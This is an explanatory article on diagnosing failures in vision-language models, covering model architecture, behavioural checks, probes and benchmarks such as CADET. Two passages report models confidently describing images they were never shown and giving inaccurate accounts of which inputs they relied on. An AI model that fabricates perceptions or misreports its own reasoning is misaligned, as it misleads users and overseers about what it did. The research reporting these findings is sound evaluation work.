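# Diagnosing failures in multimodal models with behavioural tests, probes and attention analysis

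## How a vision-language model answers a question and where it can go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about what a camera shows. When a VLM gives a wrong answer about an image, the error may have arisen at any of several stages of processing, and the answer alone doesn't show which. To try to locate the error, researchers can vary the input and observe the output, or they can measure or change the values inside the network.

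*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) starts with a photograph of a red traffic light. Someone asks what colour the light is, and the model answers "green". Either the network never encoded that the light was red, or it encoded the colour and produced the wrong word anyway. Following the question through a typical model helps show why these are different faults.

### From pixels to visual tokens

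Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is still often studied because its design is simple. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), it takes an input of 336 by 336 pixels and has a 24-layer encoder, a two-layer connector and a 32-layer language model.

The software first shrinks the photograph to the input size and cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. This step alone can lose a detail. A lamp 60 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels, a small part of one patch.

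The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. The encoder also combines information across patches, so the vector for the patch with the lamp contains some information about the pole and the street around it.

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of fixed length, 4,096 numbers in this case. The connector converts the patch vectors to that length so that the language model can use them. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, which the model processes alongside the words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix multiplication.

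Some connectors also shorten the list. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compare three open models that each start from 576 patch vectors. LLaVA passes on 576 visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring patches in fours and passes on 144, and Idefics2 compresses the whole image into 64. They write the complete model as a chain of functions:

VLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN( ψ(x) ), φ(σ) ) )

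Here x is the image and σ is the text of the question. The encoder ψ produces the patch vectors, CONN is the connector, φ turns the text into vectors, FLAT joins the two lists into one sequence, and LM is the language model that predicts the next token. Everything the language model receives about the image passes through CONN.

### From visual tokens to a word

The sequence usually starts with a system prompt containing general instructions, followed by the visual tokens and then the question (*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, 2025). It passes through the language model's layers one after another. The model holds a vector for each token, called its hidden state, and every layer updates all of these vectors. By layer 20, the hidden state of the lamp's visual token has been updated 20 times and may contain much information that the connector did not put there,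 such as the fact that the lamp belongs to a traffic light.

Each layer does two things. A feed-forward network transforms every hidden state separately, and an attention step moves information between tokens. For the attention step the layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and gives the token a weighted sum of the values. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write the weights as

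A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d + M )

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is a scaling constant tied to their length, and M is a mask that switches some connections off. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, and each one is an attention head. The weights from one token to all image patches, at one head and one layer, form an attention map. For scale: *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) works with images of 256 visual tokens, so attention spread evenly over the image would give each token a weight of 1/256, or about 0.004.

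After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the end of the sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "green" gets a higher score than "red", the model will usually print "green". It then appends the new token to the sequence and repeats the process.

The colour can reach that final position by two routes. The final token can attend directly to the lamp's visual token, or the question tokens can attend to it first and pass the colour on. An error on either route can produce the same wrong word.

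### Why the visual tokens do not depend on the question

The mask M determines which tokens can influence which. In the usual causal mask, the entry for token p drawing on token q is 0 if q comes at or before p. If q comes later, the entry is minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero. Since the image comes before the question, no visual token can draw on any word of the question, at any layer. The hidden states of the 576 visual tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the traffic light or the number of parked cars.

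The visual tokens are computed without access to the question, which makes diagnosis easier. If a classifier finds "red" in these tokens, that information cannot have come from the question. However, the encoder and the visual tokens have to preserve whatever any later question might need, because the question cannot influence what is kept.

The rule has exceptions that matter when comparing studies. A user can put the question first, and *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) notes that only a question before the image can alter the visual tokens. PaliGemma removes the mask between image and question, so its image tokens can "lookahead" at the task, according to *PaliGemma* (2024). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) explains that Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions but not to a question that follows them, whereas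 those in the related T5Gemma 2 do attend to the question.

### Where "red" can turn into "green"

The encoder may produce patch vectors that do not distinguish a red lamp from a green one. This can happen because the lamp is too small, glare hides it, or the encoder's training did not require it to preserve the difference.

The connector can introduce errors even when the image has been encoded well. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the connector as having to preserve the visual information and align it with the space in which the language model represents words. It can fail at one of these tasks while succeeding at the other. The colour may be lost when the connector merges four patch vectors into one, or it may survive in a form that the later layers cannot turn into the word "red".

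Even if the colour reaches the language model, the model may fail to use it. The attention heads that supply information to the final token may draw on a green pedestrian signal a few patches away, or no head may carry the colour forward.

Sometimes a model answers from a learned expectation instead of the image, an error called a prior override. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pig in a picture edited to change its number of legs. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B draws boxes that match the edited picture when asked to box every leg, but when asked how many legs there are, it gives the number for an unedited pig. A traffic light with the red lamp at the bottom could cause the same error.

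Other questions need a fact that no image contains. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) splits answering them into two hops: recognising the entity, then recalling something about it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photographed moth. The model confirms that it is a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, but gives its native range as the east coast of North America. If the model still fails when the question names the moth, the paper labels the fact unknown. If it succeeds, the model had the fact but did not retrieve it when shown the picture.

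Finally, a wrong answer may come from an error in an earlier step. To answer "May this car drive on?", the model must find the light that governs the car's lane, read its colour and apply a rule. If it picks the wrong light, it can answer wrongly even if it reads colours and applies rules perfectly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cascading error and distinguishes it from an intrinsic deficit, where the model lacks the ability the question was meant to test.

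### Representation failure and utilisation failure

Veikherman and colleagues distinguish two classes of error on the question about the traffic light. A representation failure occurs when the model has not encoded the visual information needed for the correct answer. If the model has encoded that information but does not use it successfully, the error is a utilisation failure. A prior override is one kind of utilisation failure.

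The definitions are clear, but applying them takes some care. Every method has to infer whether a hidden state contains "red", and it can wrongly report the colour as present or absent. The result also depends on which part of the model is tested. If the encoder captures the colour but the connector destroys it, tests can detect the information in the encoder but not in the language model's layers. Veikherman and colleagues test the language model's layers, so they would count this case as a representation failure, although a better encoder would not necessarily fix it.

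The two classes also don't cover every cause. In the moth example, the model has what it needs from the image but either lacks a fact or cannot retrieve it. This technically fits the definition of a utilisation failure, but calling it one would mislead anyone trying to fix it. Veikherman and colleagues ask only about colour, material and shape, where this problem hardly arises.

### What each family of methods observes

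Behavioural tests use only the model's answers. The tester changes the image or the question and records whether the answer changes, which works on any model that accepts queries, including commercial ones with secret weights. The other methods require access to the model's internals. Probes, which are small classifiers, and the logit lens, which translates hidden states into words, examine what the hidden states contain. Attention analysis uses the attention weights to show which image patches a token drew on, though not what information it took from them. Causal interventions such as activation patching alter a hidden state or block a connection and record the effect on the answer. Of the methods carried over from language models, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts probes and the logit lens, which passively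 map what a model encodes, with causal interventions, which change its internal states. The contrast matters because a model may encode information without using it in its predictions, a limit of probes noted in ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*.

Diagnosing the fault is worthwhile because each kind has its own remedy. If the model never encoded the lamp, a developer can raise the resolution or train a better encoder. If the model encoded the colour but didn't use it, a new encoder may not help, and the developer should work on the layers that locate and route the information. For the pig, Ding and colleagues have the model mark the legs before it answers. The developer can supply an outside source when the model lacks a fact, or name the entity in the question when the model has the fact but doesn't recall it from the picture. In a chain of steps,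 the developer should repair the one that failed, which may not be the one the benchmark was testing.

### Designs that change what researchers can measure

Unlike the design described so far, Llama 3.2 Vision keeps its image vectors out of the sequence of text tokens. Special cross-attention layers let the text tokens take information from those vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes placing one of these layers after every fourth ordinary attention layer.

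This difference matters a great deal for diagnosis. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cross-attention model does not update its image vectors from layer to layer. There is therefore no hidden state of the lamp at layer 20 to examine. Researchers can still test the encoder's output and the hidden states of the words. They can also read attention from words to patches, but only at the cross-attention layers.

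| Design | Example | Image vectors change through the language model? | Can they depend on a question that follows the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens in the sequence, causal mask | LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | No |
| Visual tokens in the sequence, no mask between image and question | PaliGemma | Yes | Yes |
| Visual tokens in the sequence, with more image features added at later layers | Qwen3-VL | Yes | No |
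| Cross-attention | Llama 3.2 Vision | No | No |

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, as well as supplying visual tokens at the input. Information about the colour of the lamp can therefore reach the language model by several routes. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, argue that we can't tell from the architecture which route a trained model relies on, so each model needs its own test.

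Attention maps may also be missing from most of a model's layers. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) describes the small model Qwen3.5-2B as having 24 layers, only six of which use full attention and so produce the usual map. The other 18 use linear attention, which takes less compute and does not calculate a separate weight for every pair of tokens. An attention-based method that works on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore need changes before it can run on a newer model. Tests that use only questions and answers do not have this problem.

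## Checking that the error is real and depends on the image

A tester should check that an error is real before looking for its cause. When a model calls a red traffic light green, the question may have been ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, or the model might give the same answer without the photograph. Four easy checks help distinguish these cases: rewording the question, shuffling the answer options, removing the image, and changing only the relevant detail in the image.

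### Asking again

Checking starts with the question and its answer key. In a pilot for *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that underspecified questions caused many apparent failures of perception. For example, "How many cars are there?" has two defensible answers if the frame cuts one car in half. They kept a question only if three people independently gave the reference answer. They also had a language model mark the answers by meaning, because exact string matching may count "Red." as wrong when the key has "red", which is a format error rather than a vision error.

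The next check is to repeat the test, because models usually choose their words partly at random and one wrong answer may be due to chance. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all k do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) applies both scores to families of elementary tasks. The top models solved 99.3% to 100% of the families on at least one of four attempts, but none solved more than 92.4% on all four. A single prompt caused most of the failures, and models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. One failure on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

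Some errors do persist when the question is repeated, which makes them worth diagnosing. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes an image of a library shelf with gaps between the books and a question about whether two more white books would fit. They would, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all answered "no" three times out of three.

Repeating the same question can't reveal a preference for one form of answer, though. A model with a yes-bias will say yes to "Is the light green?" and, in a separate conversation, to "Is the light red?" Asking both questions exposes the bias, and so does asking "What colour is the light?" In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) avoid yes/no wording in their tests and cite evidence that language models' replies to agree/disagree questions can shift sharply when the wording changes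 but the meaning doesn't.

The options in multiple-choice questions also need to be shuffled. If the model picks option B wherever "green" appears, it prefers that position, and the error isn't evidence about how it handles colour. With four options, four runs are enough to put every answer in every position once.

### Removing the image

The blank-image test compares two answers to the same question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes them as

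r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ stands for no image. If both answers are "green", the text of the question may be enough to produce the error. If the answer changes, the image had some influence, even if it was a bad one. The comparison is only a proxy, as *Mirage Probes* acknowledges. A model could read "green" off a picture and also say "green" out of habit when there is no picture, and the outputs would look the same.

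How the tester removes the image affects the model's accuracy. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. They either removed the image silently or told the model that the image was missing and that it should guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects, lower accuracy in five and the same in two. A tester who tells the model to guess will therefore tend to underestimate how many questions it can answer from text alone. Across four models and six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average when images were silently removed.

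The results for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about microscope images, show how this affects a score. Where Asadi and colleagues give only percentages, the counts in the table are calculated from them.

| Condition | Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, with images | 1,042 | 641 | 61.5% |
| All questions, images silently removed | 1,042 | 456 | 43.8% |
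| Only questions that none of three models answered correctly without the image, with images | 240 | 37 | 15.4% |

The 15.4% score doesn't measure the model's true visual accuracy. Picking at random among the five options would score about 20%, but a model can score lower because the filter keeps only questions on which the answer suggested by the text was wrong. A model that ignored the image and repeated that answer would score zero. The filter also removes questions that GPT-5.1 could have answered from the image but also got right without it, and questions that only one of the other two models guessed correctly. If the tester dropped only the 456 questions GPT-5.1 itself got right without the image, at least 185 of its 641 correct answers would remain out of 586 questions, a score of at least about 32%. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned score only for comparing the models used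 in the cleaning.

A model can answer questions about images correctly without being given the images or having memorised the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions held back from training, it beat every leading multimodal model they tried, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned which answers such questions tend to have. Memorisation adds to the problem, since public benchmarks end up in training data. Mentioning a benchmark's name was enough to raise the multimodal models' accuracy.

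The blank-image test catches a memorised item if the model can recall the answer from the question alone. It misses an item that the model recognises by its picture, because removing the picture removes the cue. To detect that kind of memorisation, the tester needs a picture the model hasn't seen.

### Changing only the detail in question

A minimal pair is two images that differ only in the detail the question asks about. For the traffic light, the tester edits the photograph so that the green lamp is lit instead of the red one, leaves everything else unchanged and asks the same question. If the model answers "red" and then "green", its answer changes with the lamp. If it answers "green" both times, it is right about the edited photograph but hasn't shown that it can tell the two apart.

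Scoring by pairs also keeps yes-bias from inflating the score. When the question for both pictures is "Is the light red?", a model that always says yes gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right. It also helps to make an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as repainting a parked car. If the answer changes anyway, the model is responding to something other than the lamp, or is just unstable.

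Su and colleagues report a failure that shows why both halves of the pair are needed. A comic-book speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four leading models were each asked three times to extract the text, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". If the bubble had contained "grito", every answer would have been correct, and nobody could have told whether the models were reading the letters or guessing from the shape of the bubble.

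*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on many images that break expectations. Most scored around 30% when naming the colours of oddly coloured objects. The paper infers that low-level perception is intact and that the models either attach colours to the wrong objects or follow their expectations. The 30% score alone doesn't support this inference. If a model gets the colour of a yellow banana right and that of a blue one wrong, expectation is a likely cause, but a model that can't perceive colours at all could produce the same result by guessing "yellow" both times. Asking the model to name the same blue in a patch on a grey background would help to separate the two explanations.

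### Comparing a model with people

These checks deal with one question at a time. Describing a model's general weaknesses requires many questions sorted by ability, and clinical psychologists have had such collections for decades. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 tests from six batteries to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. Twenty-nine of the tests came from batteries used on patients or in research on perception, and 22 came from a toolbox built on classic findings in experimental psychology.

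The models saw 1,586 stimuli, each in a separate request so that earlier trials couldn't influence later ones. They named objects, judged whether two images were the same in some respect, picked the closest match to a target, or answered yes or no. Most of the images could not have been in the training data, because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from clinical materials that aren't online. Human scores were already published for 24 tests, and the researchers collected scores for the other 27 from 60 people online.

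A model had a deficit on a test if it scored more than two standard deviations below the average healthy adult, the usual clinical threshold. On the 50 tests where this threshold could be applied, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had 18 deficits and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 16. The three models were strong and weak on much the same tests.

The models named objects from outlines and silhouettes at least as well as people do, and recognised them from different angles. They did badly at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, at matching abstract shapes, and at any task involving overlap. The clearest case is letter naming, which comes close to a minimal pair. The models matched people at naming letters printed normally, but their accuracy fell considerably when the same letters overlapped, so the errors clearly did not come from an inability to identify letters.

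The design has some weak points, most of which Tangtartharakul and Storrs point out. Naming tasks were concentrated among the tests of object recognition, so the models' good results there may partly reflect skill with the naming format. Some tests had only five trials, so one answer moves the score by 20 percentage points. Each task type had one fixed prompt, so the study did not include the rewording check. The threshold for a deficit also depends on how much people vary. If healthy adults average 98% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a model that answers 95% of the questions correctly still has a "deficit".

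In University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex. But such patients usually have trouble recognising objects too, and the models' combination of results is "incredibly rare" in people. A patient's deficit can help show which part of the brain is damaged, but the models never had that anatomy and did not lose an ability they once had. "Low-level vision" in the study refers to a stage of human vision, so a low score on it does not show that the early layers of a vision encoder are at fault. Storrs suggests that the cause is in the training data, where captions name plenty of objects but seldom give the size and position of lines.

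A deficit here means a score far below that of healthy adults on a particular test. Developers can still use such a score to decide which ability to examine.

### How the strongest models of late 2026 score

The three models in that study are now old. In 2025, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* still found GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely above chance on two variants of tests that are trivial for people and require comparing or following things across distant parts of an image. Scores on basic visual tasks have since risen a lot, though unevenly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest, a set of simple puzzles about lines and shapes.

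| Ability | Source and date | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | Rasheed and colleagues, 28 September 2026 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | Rasheed and colleagues, 28 September 2026 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | Rasheed and colleagues, 28 September 2026 | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | Rasheed and colleagues, 28 September 2026 | 82.7 | 94.0 |
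| All HumanSightBench questions (pass@3) | Su and colleagues, 13 November 2026 | 65.6 | Three of three annotators solved each question |
| Counting in HumanSightBench (pass@3) | Su and colleagues, 13 November 2026 | 27.5 | Three of three annotators solved each question |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the eight models in HumanSightBench, and no model beat its 27.5% on counting. Much of the gap between the two counting scores probably comes from the choice of questions by Su and colleagues, who removed those that models already answered well. The gap would otherwise be surprising, especially since pass@3 is the more generous measure. Their figure shows that there are many counting problems that people find easy and the best models can't do, but it isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra fails at everyday counting.

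Models are also still unreliable on harder material. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each, with tools for inspecting the images. As of 6 November 2026, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had answered 103 of them correctly all three times. 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree on 29 November that the newer GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on OpenAI's own test of image understanding, against 47.4% for GPT-6. That is a large gain, but the test is of a broader kind than the ones in the table.

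The odd mismatch between what people and models find difficult also persists in newer models. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* found that vision tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). More reasoning before answering helped models considerably on text tasks but hardly at all on vision tasks.

### Searching for failures automatically

People who write tests look for the failures they can imagine. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train a model to look for others. Their system has three parts. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it, the target model answers, and a verifier judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns. It does so by reinforcement learning, meaning that training makes the kinds of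 output that earn a high reward more likely. The reward for a question is

R = λ₁ · (δ_emb + δ_freq) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ · (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the target answered correctly, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. An invalid question receives a penalty of λ₂. A valid question receives no reward if the target answers it correctly, and if the target answers it wrongly, the reward is larger the more the question differs from earlier ones. δ_emb measures how far the question's meaning is from earlier successful questions about the same photograph. δ_freq is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the same opening words have appeared in the memory of past questions, so after nine questions starting "How many", δ_freq is 0.1 for the tenth.

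The novelty terms are needed to keep the questions varied. Without them, 66.7% of the valid questions drew a wrong answer, but the questioner kept exploiting one weakness with a few templates such as "How many…". With both terms, the rate was 47.6%, against 32.2% for an untrained questioner, and the questions covered 126 skills instead of 108. These figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 1,000 ordinary photographs.

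Running the search on larger target models shows which weaknesses shrink with size. For spotting fine differences, the failure rate fell from 58.2% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 12.2% in an 8-billion-parameter one from a newer generation. For recognising signs, it fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%.

These numbers don't measure error rates in normal use, because the questioner is designed to find hard questions. Some of the recorded failures are also marking errors. Jain and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to mark the final results, and human judges agreed with it on 75% of the answers they checked. Training adds a further risk, because a question that the verifier marks wrongly can earn the same reward as one that exposes a real failure. The output is best treated as a list of possible failures, each of which still has to go through the checks on wording, image dependence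 and minimal pairs.

### Why asking the model is a weak test

Asking the model whether it used the image would be much quicker. Javadov and colleagues tested how closely such reports match behaviour in eight open models of 2 to 35 billion parameters, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave a model one of two inputs, for instance a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked it for the film's genres and for the answer it would give if it also had the poster. Then they supplied the poster and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

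The models' answers changed far more often than the models predicted. On the film task, the median predicted rate of change was 9.6% and the median actual rate was 70.1%. On driving questions with half of the car's camera views missing, the rates were 1.8% and 28.7%. The actual rate was higher in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed. Warnings that the input was insufficient were usually right, but on the film task they appeared in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed.

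The models' reports about answers they had already given were also inaccurate. With both plot and poster available, the models claimed in 14.3% of cases that neither input alone would have produced their answer. When the researchers supplied each input alone, this was true in 38.0% of cases.

There is some evidence that self-reports contain information. For the driving questions, human annotations identify the camera view that contains the answer, and the models' own statements matched these annotations more closely than the test of removing inputs did. Javadov and colleagues treat this result with caution, because it comes from 55 questions and a model can name the right view without having relied on it. Asking for a self-report also altered some answers and lowered the open models' performance by a median of 3.6 points. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, models described X-rays they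 had not been given, and such a model can just as easily report having looked at one. Removing the image takes one more query and gives better evidence.

### What the answers cannot locate

Suppose the traffic-light error passes every check: the model answers "green" in every wording, doesn't give that answer when the photograph is missing, and gives answers that don't track the lamp's colour in a minimal pair. The error is then well established, but it could still be a representation failure or a utilisation failure, since either would produce these answers.

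Even detailed failure labels don't show where in a model an error arose. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), the paper behind Elorian's benchmark, sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes, such as misidentifying an object. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause. But "misidentified an object" describes what is wrong with the answer. It doesn't identify the layer where the model lost the object's identity, or show that the model lost it at all.

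If the model's output follows the lamp's colour across many minimal pairs in some other task, the colour must have reached the output, and the original error was a failure to use it. This happened with the pig with the edited legs, where the boxes matched the picture but the count did not. If no wording or task makes the output depend on the colour, behavioural tests can't show whether the model lacks that information or holds it in a form that the questions didn't elicit.

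## Finding the faulty step by supplying the others

When a question takes several steps, such as whether the car in a photograph may drive on, a tester who can't look inside the model can still narrow down the fault by supplying the results of some steps in the prompt. If the model answers correctly once the prompt states which traffic light applies and that it is red, it can apply the traffic rule, and the fault was probably in an earlier step. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble with the rule.

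Asking about each step separately is less informative. A model may name the colour correctly when asked for it but not use it to answer the full question. It may also do badly on a step that hardly affects the final answer.

### Splitting a task and setting its steps

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, published a systematic version of this test in September 2026, with a benchmark called CADET. They divide a task into unit tasks, each needing one ability, and connect them in a graph. An arrow from "read the colour" to "apply the rule" means that reading the colour is a prerequisite for applying the rule.

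For each prerequisite, the tester gives the model the correct answer (state 1), a wrong answer (state 0) or nothing (state ∅). The tester puts these answers in the prompt as question-and-answer pairs before the main question. When a correct answer refers to a location in the image, Hu and colleagues also draw it on the image as a box or path. They give wrong answers only as text.

A model's capability on a unit task Xᵢ is the probability that it solves Xᵢ when all the prerequisites are in the same state a:

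Cap(Xᵢ; a) = P( Xᵢ = 1 | do(all prerequisites of Xᵢ = a) )

Here Xᵢ = 1 means a correct answer, and "do" means the tester sets the state instead of observing it. The result with nothing supplied is the natural capability (NC), which is the ordinary score. Supplying correct answers gives the intrinsic capability (IC), and supplying wrong ones gives the resilience capability (RC).

The difference IC − NC measures cascading errors, and the remaining errors, 1 − IC, count as an intrinsic deficit in the step.

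### Measuring how much one step matters

To find out which prerequisite matters most for the final question, the tester changes one of them and leaves the others alone. Two scores describe the effect of a prerequisite Xᵢ:

N = max{ 0, [ P(all supplied) − P(all but Xᵢ supplied) ] / P(all supplied) }

S = max{ 0, [ P(only Xᵢ supplied) − P(nothing supplied) ] / [ 1 − P(nothing supplied) ] }

Each P is the accuracy on the final question under that condition. The N-Score (necessity) is the share of successes that disappear when only Xᵢ is missing. The S-Score (sufficiency) is the share of failures that disappear when only Xᵢ is supplied. These versions compare supplying a correct answer with supplying none, but the same formulas work for other pairs of states, such as correct and wrong answers.

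Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a task about putting pictures from several cameras in order of time. It has five prerequisites, among them locating objects, estimating the cameras' viewpoints and judging whether objects interact. Accuracy on the final question is 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the prompt supplies only the viewpoints, so

S = (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38 / 0.73 ≈ 0.52

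Supplying the viewpoints alone therefore repairs about half of the failures. The interaction step had the lowest individual accuracy, however, so a developer who set out to fix the least accurate step would have picked the wrong one.

The 0.52 is a lower bound, because the two accuracies show only the net change. Out of 100 questions, at least 38 must have gone from wrong to right. If the extra text also turned some of the 27 originally right answers wrong, the number of repairs is higher. At most, all 65 correct answers are repairs, so the share lies between 38/73 and 65/73, or 52% and 89%. It is exactly 52% only if supplying a correct answer never turns a right answer wrong, which Hu and colleagues don't assume.

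Testing every combination of five prerequisites in three states would take 3⁵ = 243 runs per question, but the tester can vary one prerequisite at a time and keep the others in the same state as each other. Comparing the effect of supplying correct answers with that of supplying none then takes 2 + 2k runs per question for k prerequisites, or 12 for five.

### What CADET found

CADET contains 10 tasks, 46 unit tasks and over 33,000 questions about photographs, sets of images and videos. People wrote all the questions and answers for the benchmark, so models can't have memorised them, but most of the images come from public collections. A second person checked every item. Hu and colleagues dropped 22% of the candidate items because they were ambiguous or impossible to annotate.

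They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models such as Gemma 4 31B, but none from the generation of GPT-6 Astra. The table gives averages over the 12 models for the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites.

| Kind of unit task | Number | Nothing supplied (NC) | Correct answers supplied (IC) | Wrong answers supplied (RC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
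| Spatial | 9 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 8 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 9 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Without help, the models do worst at "cognitive" tasks, which cover counting, arithmetic, finding causes and planning several steps. Supplying correct prerequisites raises the score on these tasks from 0.41 to 0.72 and removes 54% of the errors, which suggests that many of them come from earlier steps rather than from weak reasoning. Spatial and temporal tasks keep 75% and 72% of their errors even with correct prerequisites. On this evidence, a developer who wants better counts and explanations should look first at the steps that feed into them, while judging distances or the order of events needs to be improved directly.

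GPT-5.4 and the three best Gemini models score almost the same on cognitive tasks once they have the correct prerequisites, but they lose points in different places. Cascading errors lower GPT-5.4's score on these tasks by 0.24 and the Gemini models' scores by 0.35 to 0.37. In perception, GPT-5.4 loses more than the Gemini models do, 0.28 compared with 0.15 to 0.22.

Supplying the most useful prerequisite recovered 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That figure is probably a bit too high, because most tasks have only around 100 instances and picking the largest of several noisy results favours those that are high by chance. Still, the choice of prerequisite clearly matters. In tasks with about five prerequisites, supplying the best one recovered 76% of the gain, while supplying the one with the lowest accuracy recovered only 36%.

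A model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer. In a preliminary analysis for *Do You See Me*, a benchmark of visual perception, 29% of a leading model's correct answers to reasoning questions contained perception errors.

Giving a model a wrong answer to a prerequisite step usually causes more failures than leaving the answer out. In a task about counting notes in sheet music, leaving out the answer to one perception step while supplying the others eliminated 4% to 16% of the successes. Replacing that answer with a wrong one eliminated 27% to 73%. The models could evidently work out a missing fact much of the time, but often didn't correct a false one.

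### Naming what the picture shows

When the step in doubt is recognition, the tester can supply the name of the thing to be recognised. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven models two versions of general-knowledge questions. One version named the entity, for example Stonehenge, and included an uninformative picture such as random pixels. The other showed a photograph of Stonehenge without naming it. On average, the models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly when given the name and 42.05% when given the photograph.

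The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the photograph and answer correctly when given both the photograph and the name. This largely rules out failed recognition and missing facts as causes of error, leaving a failure to get from the picture to the fact. The gap between accuracy with text and accuracy with images was widest for handwritten digits. The models got 98.66% of sums such as 5 + 17 right when given the digit in text, but only 31.28% when they had to take it from an image.

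The same filters also widen the gap. If a model guessed correctly with the name in the prompt, the question stayed in the test, and the model would tend to repeat its guess in the named version. The researchers also removed every question that the model answered correctly when it had no name and an uninformative picture, which removes lucky guesses only from the photograph version. The 42.05% therefore doesn't estimate how often these models correctly answer questions about a landmark they recognise.

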